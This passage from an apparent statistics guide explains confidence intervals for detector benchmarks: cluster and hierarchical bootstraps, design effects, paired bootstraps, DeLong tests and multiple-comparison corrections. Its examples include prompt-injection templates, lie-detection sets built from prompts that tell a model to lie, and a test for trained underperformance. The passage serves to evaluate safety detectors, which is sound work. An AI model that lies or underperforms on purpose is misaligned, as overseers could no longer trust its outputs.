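Because the seed is fixed, the function returns this wrong interval every time, on any machine with the same random stream. The fixed seed also hides the Monte Carlo error from 100 resamples, which would be 0.0034 in the running example. Users can't change the seed without editing the code, and changing it would not expose the missing example, because the function can't draw an excluded position with any seed. Counting the draws would expose it, because each example in a pooled bootstrap should appear about $B$ times over $B$ resamples,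 and here the last one never appears.

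## Resampling when test examples are not independent

The bootstraps described so far draw one test example at a time, which treats the examples as independent. In many detector benchmarks, however, groups of examples share a source. A red team may write 20 injection templates and fill each with ten different payloads. A researcher may ask a model the same question twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored many steps from the same agent run, and hospitals supply several scans of the same patient. Statisticians call each such group a cluster, and a detector tends to succeed or fail on much of a cluster at once.

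Suppose a detector misses all ten injections from one template because the template is oddly worded. The ten misses reflect a single weakness, but a bootstrap that draws single examples treats them as independent, so most resamples contain roughly ten of them. A new set of 20 templates might include no template of that kind, or three. The interval leaves out that variation, so it is too narrow.

### Which unit to draw

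The evaluator should resample the unit that will be new when the detector is in use. If attackers will write their own templates, that means resampling whole templates. If the detector will only meet the 20 templates in the test set with new payloads, it is correct to keep the templates fixed and resample payloads within each one.

Anglin asks the same question about texts by different people, namely whether the classifier will be applied to people outside the labelled data. If so, she also advises splitting the training and test data by person. Otherwise the model can learn the habits of people who appear in both, and the test result will be too good.

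A shared source does not by itself make ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. In one simulation, Anglin drew 1,200 texts at random from a population of texts, regardless of who wrote them. The sample had about 2.6 texts per person, yet the ordinary intervals had about 95% coverage. The intervals become unreliable when researchers first pick a limited number of people, or write a limited number of templates, and then take many examples from each.

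The choice of resampling unit can greatly change the width of a confidence interval. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions*, compared two ways of compressing medical images on 43,910 test images from 40 datasets. The better one improved reconstruction quality by 2.81 decibels on average. They resampled whole datasets, keeping all the images in each, and got an interval of 2.10 to 3.37 decibels. Quality improved for 92.7% of images, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.9 decibels if the gains are roughly normal. Resampling single images would then have given an interval of about 0.02 decibels on either side of the average.

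### The design effect

A short formula shows how much clustering matters for a TPR measured at a fixed threshold on $K$ clusters of $m$ positives each, so that $n=Km$. Each positive counts as 1 if the detector flags it and 0 if not, and these outcomes have variance $\sigma^2$. The intra-class correlation $\rho$ is the correlation between two outcomes in the same cluster. The formula assumes that different clusters are independent.

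The variance follows from adding up covariances, as it did for AUROC. Each of the $n$ outcomes has covariance $\sigma^2$ with itself and $\rho\sigma^2$ with each of the $m-1$ others in its cluster. Therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(\widehat{\text{TPR}})=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+\rho(m-1)\bigr].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would be equally informative. The width of the interval grows with the square root of the design effect.

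For 200 positives from 20 templates and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the design effect is $1+0.1\times9=1.9$, and the effective sample size is 105. If the detector flags 40.5% of the positives, the half-width of the interval rises from 6.8 to 9.4 points. AUROC behaves similarly because it is the average of $V_i$, the share of negatives that positive $i$ outscores, over all positives. If these shares have the same intra-class correlation and the negatives are independent, the standard error for the detector with an AUROC of 0.93 rises from 0.0127 to 0.0174, and its interval widens from 0.905–0.955 to 0.896–0.964.

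Even a correlation of 0.1 matters when clusters are large, because the formula multiplies it by $m-1$. As the clusters grow, the variance approaches $\rho\sigma^2/K$, so the effective sample size cannot exceed $K/\rho$. Twenty templates with a $\rho$ of 0.1 give an effective sample size of at most 200, even with a million payloads. Anglin gives an example with 400 texts, a true rate of 90% and the same $\rho$. The confidence interval's half-width is 4.3 percentage points with ten texts per person and 9.3 with 50. A benchmark builder limited to 400 examples should therefore spread them over as many templates as possible.

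When cluster sizes differ, Anglin suggests using the average size for $m$, which works if the sizes are similar. If they differ a lot, $\sum m_k^2/n$ is better, where $m_k$ is the size of cluster $k$, because large clusters contain most of the correlated pairs. With one template of 100 examples and ten templates of ten examples each, the average size gives a design effect of 2.7 and $\sum m_k^2/n$ gives 6.4.

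The evaluator can estimate $\rho$ from the results. For equal clusters, let $M_b$ be $m$ times the sample variance of the cluster averages, and let $M_w$ be the average of the sample variances within clusters. Then

$$\hat\rho=\frac{M_b-M_w}{M_b+(m-1)M_w}.$$

Accounting for clustering can also make an interval narrower. Suppose each question in a lie-detection test set has one honest and one deceptive reply, and some questions raise the scores of both. The deceptive reply then scores above more of the honest replies, which raises the AUROC, but fewer deceptive replies score above its honest partner, which lowers it. These effects partly cancel, so the AUROC varies less than it would if the replies were independent. A bootstrap that resamples replies individually instead of in pairs therefore gives an interval that is too wide.

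### Cluster and hierarchical bootstraps

The cluster bootstrap needs no estimate of $\rho$ and works for any metric:

1. List the clusters. If each cluster contains only one class, as with attack templates and harmless email threads, make a separate list for each class.
2. From each list, draw as many clusters as it contains, with replacement.
3. Put every example from each drawn cluster into the resample. A cluster drawn twice goes in twice.
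4. Compute the metric. For TPR at a fixed FPR, find the threshold again from the resampled negatives.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 $B$ times and read off the percentiles.

The hierarchical bootstrap changes only step 3. For each drawn cluster, the program draws as many examples as the cluster contains, again with replacement, instead of taking each example once. If a cluster comes up twice, the program makes two separate draws from it.

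The second draw may look like an improvement, since new clusters would also contain new examples. But the averages of the original clusters already differ for both reasons. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between clusters and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance within them, the true variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right).$$

The cluster bootstrap estimates this variance correctly apart from a factor of $(K-1)/K$. The hierarchical bootstrap adds another $\sigma_w^2(m-1)/(m^2K)$, so it counts most of the within-cluster variance twice. With 20 clusters and $\rho = 0.1$, the hierarchical bootstrap's standard error is about 20% too large for clusters of three and 8% too large for clusters of 30. The cluster bootstrap's standard error is 2.5% too small in both cases.

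Overestimating the standard error does not always make a confidence interval worse. With few clusters, the estimated standard error is itself uncertain, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small. The correct multiplier comes from the $t$ distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, where $K$ is the number of clusters. For 20 clusters it is 2.09, which is 7% larger. With 30 examples per cluster, the hierarchical bootstrap's overestimate happens to be about the right size to compensate.

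### Three texts per person or thirty

Anglin's simulations agree with this calculation. She simulated 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The classifier's chance of labelling a text correctly varied between people, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes $\rho$ about 0.11. She then drew samples of 5 to 50 people, with an average of either three or 30 texts each, and took 1,000 resamples for each bootstrap interval.

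With 30 texts per person, an Agresti–Coull interval that ignored the clustering contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. The design effect predicts this. It is about 4.2, so the interval extends 0.95 true standard errors on either side instead of 1.96, which corresponds to 66% coverage. At 20 people, the methods that allow for clustering did much better:

| Method, 20 people with about 30 texts each | Coverage |
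|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull with the effective sample size | 93.0% |
| Agresti–Coull with the effective sample size and the $t$ correction | 94.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap with a pseudo-person | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap with a pseudo-person | 94.7% |

Before resampling, Anglin adds a pseudo-person, an artificial cluster with one hit and one miss, for the same reason that she adds pseudo-counts to independent data. Without the pseudo-person, the cluster bootstrap's coverage never reached 95% in this setting and stayed below 90% with fewer than 20 people.

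With three texts per person, ignoring the clusters reduced coverage less. The ordinary bootstrap's coverage averaged about 92%, again consistent with the design effect of 1.2. Coverage was close to 95% for the cluster bootstrap with a pseudo-person and consistently above 95% for the hierarchical version. Anglin therefore recommends the cluster version for clusters of about three. For larger clusters she prefers the corrected formula, or the hierarchical bootstrap for metrics that have no formula.

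To apply the $t$ correction by hand, the evaluator multiplies the effective sample size by $(1.96/t)^2$ and uses the result as $n$ in the Agresti–Coull or Wilson formula. For the 20 templates, this reduces the effective sample size from 105 to 92. The Wilson interval for a TPR of 40.5% is then 31.1% to 50.7%, compared with 33.9% to 47.4% for 200 independent positives.

These simulations used one value of $\rho$ and one true rate, and Anglin gives no typical values of $\rho$ for real text. A detector that depends heavily on a template's wording could have a much higher $\rho$.

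### When each person appears in many pairs

In face matching, the same person appears in many pairs of photographs, as in Ahmed and Imtiaz's biometric comparison. The pairs cannot be divided into clusters that share no people, because a pair showing two different people belongs to both people's clusters.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, tested six confidence intervals for test examples that are not independent. Their main simulation had 50 people with five images each, which gives 500 pairs of the same person and 30,625 pairs of different people. The FPR is the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts as a match. The miss rate (1 − TPR) is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects.

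Two of the four bootstraps, the subsets bootstrap and the two-level bootstrap, gave intervals for the FPR that were too narrow at every level tested. The subsets bootstrap draws people and includes all the comparisons that involve each drawn person. Suppose each person $i$ raises or lowers the error rate of their comparisons by an amount $a_i$ with variance $\sigma_a^2$, so that a comparison between $i$ and $j$ is affected by $a_i+a_j$. Averaged over all comparisons of $G$ people, the effect is twice the mean of the $a_i$, which has variance $4\sigma_a^2/G$. The subsets bootstrap redraws only the first person in each comparison and keeps the second, so it gives a variance of only $\sigma_a^2/G$. With many people, its interval is half as wide as it should be, and a 95% interval would have a coverage of about 67%. The two-level bootstrap also redraws individual comparisons, but this does not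 correct the problem.

The vertex bootstrap avoids the error by resampling people and using only the comparisons between those drawn. If it draws one person three times and another twice, each comparison between them counts six times. The double-or-nothing bootstrap randomly gives each person a weight of 0 or 2 and multiplies the two weights in each pair. Both methods had close to 95% coverage at an FPR of 1%. At 0.1%, their intervals were too wide because both methods overstate the chance variation in individual comparisons.

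All four bootstraps failed badly at a miss rate of 0.1%. With 500 same-person pairs, the chance of seeing no misses is at least $0.999^{500}$, or 61%, and it is higher if misses cluster in particular people. The interval then has no width, as in the earlier case of 20 hits in 20, so coverage can't exceed about 39%, however the bootstrap handles the overlap.

The Wilson interval held up in these simulations once Fogliato and colleagues corrected it for dependence. They estimate the variance of the FPR from

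$$\operatorname{Var}(\widehat{\text{FPR}})=\frac{2}{G(G-1)}\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y_{12})+\frac{4(G-2)}{G(G-1)}\operatorname{Cov}(\bar Y_{12},\bar Y_{13}),$$

where $\bar Y_{12}$ is the error rate over all comparisons between persons 1 and 2. The covariance term accounts for the person two comparisons share. Dividing $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ by this variance, with $\hat p$ the observed FPR, gives an effective sample size for the Wilson formula. The formula itself solves the problem near zero, as it does for independent data.

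They also set a minimum effective sample size for when the data contain too few errors to estimate a variance. For the miss rate, the minimum is the number of people. With 50 people and no misses, the upper limit is 7.1%, while a Wilson interval that treats the 500 pairs as independent would give 0.8%.

Fogliato and colleagues also tested methods on real photographs, repeatedly drawing 50 people from MORPH, a collection of about 400,000 mugshots of 65,000 people. When the true miss rate was 1%, all the methods tested on these photographs, including the corrected Wilson interval, had coverage below 95%. They suggest that results for different people may be dependent if their photographs were taken on the same day with the same camera and lighting, which their correction doesn't allow for. The true rates were also estimates. The corrected Wilson interval is still the best choice of the six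 for low error rates, but it relies on the evaluator identifying every important source of dependence.

For a TPR at a fixed FPR, they suggest computing the corrected interval for the FPR and finding the thresholds at its two ends. The evaluator then computes an interval for the miss rate at each threshold and reports the range from the lowest endpoint of the two intervals to the highest. This range is usually too cautious, so they advise adjusting the confidence level of the FPR interval to the sample.

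### New questions or new prompts?

Cooney and colleagues built Varied Deception, a test set for lie detectors with about 5,000 replies to trivia questions that the model can answer correctly under a neutral prompt. For each question, they generated one reply with an honesty prompt and one with a lying prompt, each picked at random from a pool of 64. The lying prompts include pressure, roleplay and direct instructions, and half of them tell the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

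There are about 2,500 questions, each with one positive and one negative. Each lying prompt accounts for about 39 positives, and each honesty prompt for about 39 negatives. The same data support two different confidence intervals, depending on what would be new in a future test set.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of 2,500 lies at a fixed threshold. If a repeat of the test would use new questions but take the model's prompts from the same pool, the lies are independent draws, and the 95% confidence interval has a half-width of $1.96\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/2500}$, or 1.6 percentage points. For AUROC, the evaluator resamples questions and keeps the honest and deceptive replies to each question together.

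If the prompts would be new, each lying prompt is a cluster. The half-width then depends on $\rho$, for which the table assumes three values:

| Assumed $\rho$ within a lying prompt | Design effect | Effective number of positives | Half-width for new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 1,811 | 1.8 points |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 520 | 3.4 points |
| 0.3 | 12.4 | 201 | 5.5 points |

There is some reason to expect that $\rho$ is not tiny. Cooney and colleagues note that a roleplay prompt may lead the model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case its reply is not a lie by their definition. Such a prompt could leave most of its 39 replies with the wrong label.

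The evaluator gets the interval for new prompts by resampling 64 lying prompts and, separately, 64 honesty prompts, each with all its replies. If the metric is TPR at a fixed threshold, the evaluator does not also need to resample the questions, because each question appears under only one lying prompt and the prompts' results already vary with the questions they received. For AUROC, this procedure ignores the pairing of each lie with its honest partner, which will usually make the interval slightly too wide.

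If every question had been asked with every prompt, drawing only prompts would leave the same questions in every resample. The evaluator would have to draw both prompts and questions, then weight each reply by the number of times its prompt was drawn times the number of times its question was drawn. The vertex bootstrap weights each face comparison in the same way, using the number of times each of the two people was drawn.

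Most claims about lie detection need the interval for new prompts, since a deployed model is unlikely to receive any of these 64. Cooney and colleagues tuned their detectors on separate questions and prompts, which fits this view. That tuning set had 3,000 replies but only ten prompts of each kind. At a $\rho$ of 0.1, its 1,500 lies are statistically equivalent to only 94 independent ones.

### Fewer than about 20 clusters

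The cluster bootstrap becomes unreliable when there are few clusters. With $K$ clusters, its variance is too small by a factor of $(K-1)/K$, which is a shortfall of 5% with 20 clusters, 20% with five and 50% with two. Its percentiles also become coarse, because five clusters allow only 126 different resamples.

Iparragirre, Lumley and Barrio (2026), in *Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data*, tested bootstrap confidence intervals for AUROC on clustered samples. They divided a simulated population into five strata of 20 clusters each, then sampled two, four, eight or ten clusters from each stratum. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples individual people, had the lowest coverage, and doubling the number of people without adding clusters lowered it further. A bootstrap that drew as many clusters per stratum as the sample contained had better coverage, but it was still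 below the nominal level, especially with only two or four clusters per stratum.

Two methods came close to the intended coverage. One draws one cluster fewer than the sample contains in each stratum and increases the weights to compensate, which removes the $(K-1)/K$ error. The other is a jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time. Without strata, its variance for AUROC is

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\widehat A)=\frac{K-1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\widehat A_{-k}-\widehat A\bigr)^2,$$

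where $\widehat A_{-k}$ is the AUROC without cluster $k$. It requires only $K$ calculations and no random numbers.

For a detector tested on about five to 20 clusters, the jackknife is a good choice for AUROC, and the Wilson or Agresti–Coull formula with the effective sample size is a good choice for a TPR at a fixed threshold. Iparragirre and colleagues used a multiplier of 1.96 for the jackknife, but Anglin's results suggest that the $t$ multiplier, which is 2.26 for ten clusters and 2.78 for five, is safer. The estimate of $\rho$ is very uncertain with so few clusters, so it helps to repeat the calculation with a higher $\rho$.

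With fewer than about five clusters, publishing the result for each one is more informative. The evaluator can still give an interval if it is labelled as covering only new examples from the same clusters. Cooney and colleagues tested for one hidden behaviour, trained underperformance at mathematics, in two closely related models. They plot standard errors across models, but with only two models, a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the mean. Even that interval would cover only new models with the same behaviour.

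## Comparing two detectors on the same test set

Suppose the first detector has an AUROC of 0.93 and a second has 0.95 on the same 200 positives and 1,000 negatives. For simplicity, assume both have a standard error of 0.0127. Their 95% intervals then run from 0.905 to 0.955 and from 0.925 to 0.975. This overlap doesn't show that the detectors are equally good, or even that the data can't separate them, though readers often take it that way.

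The overlap rule is too strict even for detectors tested on separate data. These two intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 0.050, which is 1.96 times the sum of the standard errors. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the difference is only $\sqrt{2}\times0.0127$, or 0.018, and a gap of 0.035 is already significant at the 5% level. When the detectors share a test set, their errors usually cancel much more.

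Confidence intervals that don't overlap show a difference between the two detectors, as long as each interval is wide enough, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two standard errors.

### The variance of a difference

Two detectors tested on the same examples share much of their luck. If the test set happens to contain several unusually subtle lies, both AUROCs will probably come out low, and subtraction removes the shared part of the error. To see how much, write $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the errors in the two estimated AUROCs. The error in the difference is $e_1-e_2$, and squaring it and averaging over repeated test sets gives

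$$\operatorname{Var}(\widehat A_1-\widehat A_2)=\text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2-2r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates over repeated test sets. With equal standard errors, this simplifies to $\text{SE}\sqrt{2(1-r)}$ for the standard error of the difference.

| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | Smallest gap whose 95% interval excludes zero |
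|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0180 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 0.0127 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 | 0.0080 | 0.016 |
| 0.95 | 0.0040 | 0.008 |

At a correlation of $r = 0.8$, the interval for the gap of 0.02 runs from 0.004 to 0.036. An analysis that treats the detectors as independent gives −0.015 to 0.055, and would need a test set five times as large to produce an interval as narrow as the paired one. Readers can't calculate $r$ from published intervals, so they need both detectors' scores on each example to make the paired comparison.

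For TPR at thresholds fixed in advance, the calculation needs only the positives on which the detectors disagree. Suppose the first detector catches 81 of 200 positives and the second catches 94. Both catch 76, so 5 are caught only by the first and 18 only by the second. With $b$ and $c$ for these two counts and $n$ for the number of positives, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

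or 2.4 percentage points. The gap of 6.5 points has an interval of 1.9 to 11.1 points. If the detectors were independent, it would run from −3.2 to 16.2. McNemar's exact test uses the same counts: if the detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be a fair coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 5 would occur about 1% of the time.

In *TRAPS*, Banik, Ghafoor and colleagues (2026) trained three neural networks to predict treatment and six-month survival from gene activity in five cancers. For breast cancer survival, a network called BINN had an AUROC of 0.66 (0.60 to 0.72) and one called GraphPath had 0.56 (0.50 to 0.61). These intervals overlap, but the paired interval for the difference, 0.026 to 0.178, excludes zero. Pairing isn't the only reason for the contrast, because the separate intervals describe variation over five random splits of the data, while the paired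 interval comes from resampling test patients.

### The paired bootstrap

The paired bootstrap estimates the variation in the difference directly, so the evaluator doesn't need to know $r$:

1. Put both detectors' scores in one table, with one row per test example. Match the rows by a permanent identifier, not by position in two files.
2. Draw one set of rows with replacement, each class separately. If the examples form clusters, draw whole clusters.
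3. Compute the metric for both detectors on the drawn rows.
4. Store the difference between the two results.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 $B$ times and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the stored differences.

Drawing separate rows for each detector would bring back the independent analysis. Sorting each detector's resampled values before subtracting causes the opposite error, an interval that is far too narrow when the two sets of values have a similar spread. Sorting pairs the lowest value of one detector with the lowest of the other, and so on up the lists, so the differences barely vary.

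For TPR at a fixed FPR, step 3 includes finding each detector's threshold from its scores on the drawn negatives. The code below uses either the earlier `auroc` function or a function for TPR as its metric.

```python
def tpr_at_fpr(pos, neg, fpr=0.01):
    k = int(fpr * len(neg) + 1e-9)          # rounds down
    threshold = np.sort(neg)[len(neg) - k]  # fails if k is zero
    return np.mean(pos >= threshold)

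def paired_interval(a_pos, a_neg, b_pos, b_neg, metric,
                    B=9999, seed=1):
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    diff = np.empty(B)
    for r in range(B):
        i = rng.integers(0, len(a_pos), size=len(a_pos))
        j = rng.integers(0, len(a_neg), size=len(a_neg))
        diff[r] = (metric(b_pos[i], b_neg[j])
                   - metric(a_pos[i], a_neg[j]))
    diff.sort()
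    k = (B + 1) // 40
    gap = metric(b_pos, b_neg) - metric(a_pos, a_neg)
    return gap, diff[k - 1], diff[B - k]
```

Pairing often helps less at a strict FPR, because the threshold depends on the few highest-scoring negatives, and these may differ between detectors. In the running example, the TPR at 1% FPR has a standard error of 5.7 points. If both detectors have that standard error, the gap between them has to exceed about 7 points to be statistically significant at a correlation of 0.8, and about 11 points at 0.5.

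Comparing detectors at different FPRs can mislead. Shuai set the thresholds for an FPR of at most 10% on the validation recordings. In the test recordings, MobileNetV3, a small network, caught 97 of 132 targets, while LeJEPA-B, a larger one, caught 89. But MobileNetV3 also flagged 13.7% of the negatives, against 9.0% for LeJEPA-B. When Shuai averaged the TPR over all FPRs up to 20%, LeJEPA-B scored 0.670 and MobileNetV3 0.613. Over ten other ways of dividing the participants, the averages were 0.681 and 0.674, so the two probably perform similarly.

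Ahmed and Imtiaz ran a paired bootstrap on their two face-matching systems. In all 200 resamples, FaceNet had the higher AUROC and ArcFace had the higher TPR at 0.1% FPR. Some people appear in more than one image pair, which is still a problem because pairing the detectors cancels errors common to both but does not make dependent examples independent.

Both detectors must also have the same positives and negatives, which is easy to overlook when the examples are a language model's own answers. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself*, Phalod (2026) tested whether a model's confidence separates its right answers to multiple-choice questions from its wrong ones. One score, self-verification, is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. The main baseline uses the average log-probability of the words in the answer, and both scores are applied to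 the same answers. A second baseline uses the sum instead, which can select a different answer to the same question, so a gap in AUROC between it and self-verification reflects a change in the answers as well as in the quality of the confidence score. Phalod computed bootstrap intervals only for the comparison with the main baseline.

### The paired DeLong test

DeLong's method gives the variance of an AUROC difference without resampling. For each positive, take the share of negatives it outscores under the second detector and subtract the share under the first. Do the same for each negative with the share of positives that outscore it. If $s_{DV}^2$ and $s_{DW}^2$ are the sample variances of these two lists of differences, then

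$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\widehat A_2-\widehat A_1)=\frac{s_{DV}^2}{n_+}+\frac{s_{DW}^2}{n_-}.$$

Subtracting the two detectors' results example by example accounts for the correlation between them. The test divides the AUROC difference by its standard error to get $z$, and the difference is significant at the 5% level if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. In the running example, with a correlation of 0.8, $z$ is 2.5.

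The method assumes that both detectors are fixed and that the test data played no part in training them. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* (Chen, Samuelson and colleagues, 2013) checked it under those conditions by simulating 20,000 test sets for each of 18 set-ups in which two detectors had the same true AUROC. Depending on the set-up, the method wrongly found a difference in 4.4% to 5.4% of the test sets, close to the intended 5%.

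The DeLong test fails when researchers compare nested models on the data they used for training. A model is nested in a larger one if the larger one uses all the same inputs and adds more. For example, a probe that reads layer 20 of a language model is nested in one that reads layers 20 and 21. Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012) warned against this use in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models*. If the extra input is useless, training gives it a weight near zero and the models rank the examples almost identically. The tiny difference in AUROC doesn't follow a normal distribution, so comparing $z$ with 1.96 is wrong. In practice the test rejects the null hypothesis too rarely and can miss a useful input.

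Researchers disagree somewhat about the cause of the problem. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* objects to comparing the AUROCs of nested models at all, and recommends testing the new input's contribution within the model. Chen and colleagues blame the reuse of training data, and their simulations support the test for models that stay fixed. Their position seems right for detectors, because an evaluator can freeze both probes and compare them on new examples, whether or not the probes are nested. The result applies only to those two trained probes, though, and doesn't show whether layer 21 contains useful information that a probe could learn to use with more training data.

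Cross-validation also breaks the method's assumptions. It divides the data into, say, ten parts and trains ten models, each tested on the part left out of its training. The models share most of their training data, and each part used to test one model helps train the other nine. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured the effect by comparing models trained on two copies of a dataset, with the same share of labels scrambled at random in each. Neither copy should produce better models on average, yet DeLong's test found a significant difference 21% of the time. This rose to 77% when they repeated the cross-validation 30 times and used all the results.

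Some of that excess comes from real differences between the trained models, because DeLong's test compares particular models. Zeng and colleagues were asking whether one training set-up is better on average, which requires an estimate of the variation between training runs. Still, 97% of the 210 biomedical studies whose tests they could assess mistakenly treated the results from different parts of a cross-validation as independent.

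### Bootstrap p-values

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two detectors were equally good. The paired bootstrap gives an approximate one from the share of stored differences on the far side of zero. If $c$ is the smaller of two counts, the differences at or below zero and those at or above it, the two-sided p-value is

$$p=\frac{2(c+1)}{B+1},$$

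or 1 if the formula gives more. It falls below 5% in almost exactly the cases where the 95% percentile interval excludes zero.

Adding one to the count prevents a p-value of zero. Even if all $B$ differences favour the same detector, another resample might not. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$ for a one-sided test and twice that for a two-sided test. The two-sided minimum is 0.0002 with 9,999 resamples and about 0.01 with the 200 that Ahmed and Imtiaz used. Their resamples all favoured the same detector, which supports "p ≤ 0.01" but no smaller bound.

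A p-value above 5% does not show that two detectors are equal. To support a claim that they are nearly equal, the evaluator should choose the largest difference that would be unimportant and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin in either direction. A paired interval from −0.004 to 0.006 rules out an AUROC difference above 0.01, but one from −0.03 to 0.05 does not.

### Many comparisons at once

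Twenty comparisons between equally good detectors will produce one significant result on average at the 5% level. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons $m$, so each comparison uses a p-value threshold of $0.05/m$ or a confidence interval at level $1-0.05/m$. This keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%, whether or not the comparisons are independent.

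Phalod compared self-verification with the main baseline for five models, two sets of questions and two wordings of the verification prompt. This gave 20 paired intervals, each from 2,000 resamples. Phalod did not correct them for multiple comparisons and describes them as exploratory. Thirteen of the 20 intervals exclude zero, but only nine would after a Bonferroni correction, with standard errors estimated from the interval widths.

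The six large gains on science questions, between 0.21 and 0.33, are well outside the range of statistical uncertainty. The two gains of about 0.07 for the model Qwen-7B, on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, are within that range, although Phalod calls that model the only clearly positive case on those questions.

The Holm correction gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. On Phalod's results, it adds a tenth finding, a loss of 0.09 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B. The p-value is about 0.004 and the limit is 0.0045. With only 2,000 resamples, a p-value that small depends on three or four of them, so a new seed could easily reverse the decision.

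Shuai made six comparisons on two metrics and drew 50,000 paired resamples of participants, which was enough to correct for all 12 intervals. Each corrected interval is a 99.58% interval, which leaves 0.21% in each tail, or about 104 resamples. The larger version of one image encoder caught 8.3 points more of the targets than the smaller version, but the corrected interval ran from −0.8 to 19.0 points. Scaling it back to 95% gives roughly 2 to 16 points, which excludes zero, so the correction changed the conclusion.

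The number of comparisons grows quickly when researchers test every detector against every other. The fifteen detectors that Liu compared form 105 pairs, which would require p-values below 0.0005. Choosing one baseline in advance and comparing the others with it leaves 14 comparisons. The count should include comparisons that the researchers ran but did not report.

### Significant results from too few examples

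Correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix an unreliable interval. Banik and colleagues made 45 comparisons without a correction, but they did not interpret results where the smaller class had fewer than 15 test examples over the five splits. This excluded four of their 15 combinations of cancer and outcome.

The rule prevented a serious error on thyroid cancer survival, where only one of the 109 patients had died within six months. A network called PATH beat BINN by 0.593 in AUROC (interval 0.462 to 0.722, p < 0.001). Every usable resample contains that patient as its only negative, so the interval does not account for any variation among patients who die.

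The size of the gap is also suspect. In the one test set that included this patient, the AUROCs were 0.30 for PATH and 0.20 for BINN, a gap of 0.10. The bootstrap's gap of 0.593 equals 32/54, which suggests that the analysis compared the patient with 54 survivors from all five test sets. Separately trained copies of each network would have scored most of those survivors, and their scores may not be on the same scale. Shuai avoids this problem by computing the ROC curve within each test set and averaging the results.

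Without the four excluded combinations, 33 comparisons remain. Three have p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce one or two. Only BINN's advantage over PATH on breast cancer survival, with a reported p-value of 0.001, is below the Bonferroni limit of 0.0015. The evidence that BINN predicts survival best is therefore weaker than the uncorrected results suggest.

### When one detector was tuned on the test set

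A paired comparison is fair only if neither detector has benefited from the test examples. Suppose researchers try a probe on 20 layers of a model, keep the layer with the highest AUROC on the test set, and compare it with a detector that had no such tuning. Let all 21 have the same true AUROC, a standard error of 0.0127 and a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The best of the 20 will be about 0.011 ahead of the untuned detector on average. A paired test will find it significantly better about 21% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. (Probes on neighbouring layers usually have a higher correlation, which makes the advantage smaller.)

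The bootstrap can't detect the bias from choosing a detector's layer on the test set, because it takes the chosen layer as given and resamples the examples that made it look good. Tuning both detectors on the test set is still unfair, since the one with more settings to try gains more. The evaluator should tune both on separate validation data, with similar effort, and then compare them once on examples that neither has used.

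Tuning can also happen gradually, as researchers reuse the same test set over many experiments. All of Shuai's participants had appeared in earlier experiments, so Shuai does not present even the corrected intervals as fresh confirmation. That would require recordings of new people.

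## Measuring how much the result changes when the detector is retrained

The paired interval in the last section, 0.004 to 0.036 for an AUROC gap of 0.02, applies only to two specific sets of trained weights. Retraining both detectors from new seeds would change their scores and the gap. Suppose retraining changes each detector's true AUROC with a standard deviation of 0.010. The true gap between a new pair of detectors then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\times0.010$, or 0.014, before adding any error from the test set.

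### One trained detector or the whole recipe

A recipe is everything that produces a detector: the training data, the architecture, the settings and the procedure for choosing among them. An ordinary bootstrap interval is conditional on one trained detector, so it would be the same even if every other seed produced a useless detector.

This conditional interval suits a company that is about to deploy one fixed set of weights. It is not enough for a paper that recommends a training method, or for a company that retrains its detector every month and still quotes the test result from January, because their claims are about the training method rather than a single trained model.

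### How large the variation is

Gulati and Wunder trained each probe from five different sets of starting weights. The standard deviation of AUROC across these runs was between 0.003 and 0.014. The test set in the running example, with 200 positives and 1,000 negatives, gives a standard error of 0.0127, so retraining can change the AUROC about as much as the choice of test examples does.

Their published detector averages the scores of the five networks, which should make it more stable than any one of them, but training variation could still change one of their conclusions. For Gemma 3 on school mathematics problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.030 higher than that of the model's own judgement, with a conditional interval of 0.001 to 0.063. Including a training standard deviation of about 0.004 for the averaged detector would bring the lower end to zero. If averaging five networks divides the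 standard deviation by $\sqrt5$, a single network would need a standard deviation of about 0.009, which is within the range they measured.

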